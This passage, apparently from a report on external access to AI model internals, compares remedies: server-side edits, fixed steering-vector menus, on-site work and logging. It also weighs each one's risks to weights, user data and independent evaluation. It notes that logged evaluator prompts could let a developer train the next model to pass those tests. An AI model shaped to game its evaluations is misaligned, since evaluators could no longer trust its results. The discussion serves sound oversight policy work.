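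Edits also slow the service little if a separate server handles them. That server can run with prefix caching and speculative decoding switched off, so only the researchers wait longer. But the developer has to pay for the GPUs that hold the extra copy of the model.

#### Other users

A shared server can produce the errors with mixed batches and prefix caching described earlier. It could also give one user a handle to another's data, and a stored activation may reveal something about the prompt it came from. Using a separate copy of the model with no customer traffic protects customers from these problems. Without a separate copy, the server also has to tie each handle to an account.

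### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main risks it reduces | Methods it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| running edits on the developer's server, with payloads made there | theft of weights, leaks of activations | steering, patching, mean, resample and directional ablation | only edits that the developer has anticipated |
| fixed menu of vectors | the same, plus misuse through the user's own vectors | steering with the listed vectors | the developer decides what anyone can test |
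| work on the developer's premises | theft and leaks, through supervision | all, if evaluators may run their own code | very few people can take part |
| logging | repeated probing and misuse, after the fact | all | the developer sees the evaluators' tests |

A fixed menu of vectors is the easiest option to review, because the developer can try every vector before anyone uses it, so it suits products and teaching. It is a poor basis for independent evaluation, because evaluators can look only for problems the developer has already found vectors for.

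Building vectors on the server from the evaluator's prompts gives the evaluator much more freedom, because they choose what each vector represents. The developer can no longer check every vector in advance, and would have to rely on limiting the strength and layers of the edits and on reviewing the replies.

Outsiders can change the most when they work on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that physical controls can protect sensitive systems better than remote access does, though evaluators in the building may come across secrets unrelated to their work. They suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. *Expanding External Access* adds temporary accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person's role requires. Both measures would work for an evaluator running NNsight or a similar tool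 on a machine that holds a checkpoint but can't connect to the outside.

The main limit is the number of people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of the security experts in Global Security Mag, argues that six researchers with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That would leave them less time for interpretability experiments. Outsiders also can't repeat the results, and may not hear of them. Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing anything about OpenAI's internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property. That could plausibly include a layer number or the width of a vector, and a patching result is hard to check without its layer.

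Logs are useful alongside any of the other remedies. *Expanding External Access* recommends audit trails that record who connected and what they did. If each request is a form with a site, positions, strength and handle, the log needs only a few lines per request. But an evaluator's prompts are its tests, so if the log stores them in full, the developer could train the next model to pass them. An outside body could hold the prompts and give the developer only the settings and the number of runs. The developer could then detect 67 million requests for scores without learning what an evaluator was trying to make the model say.
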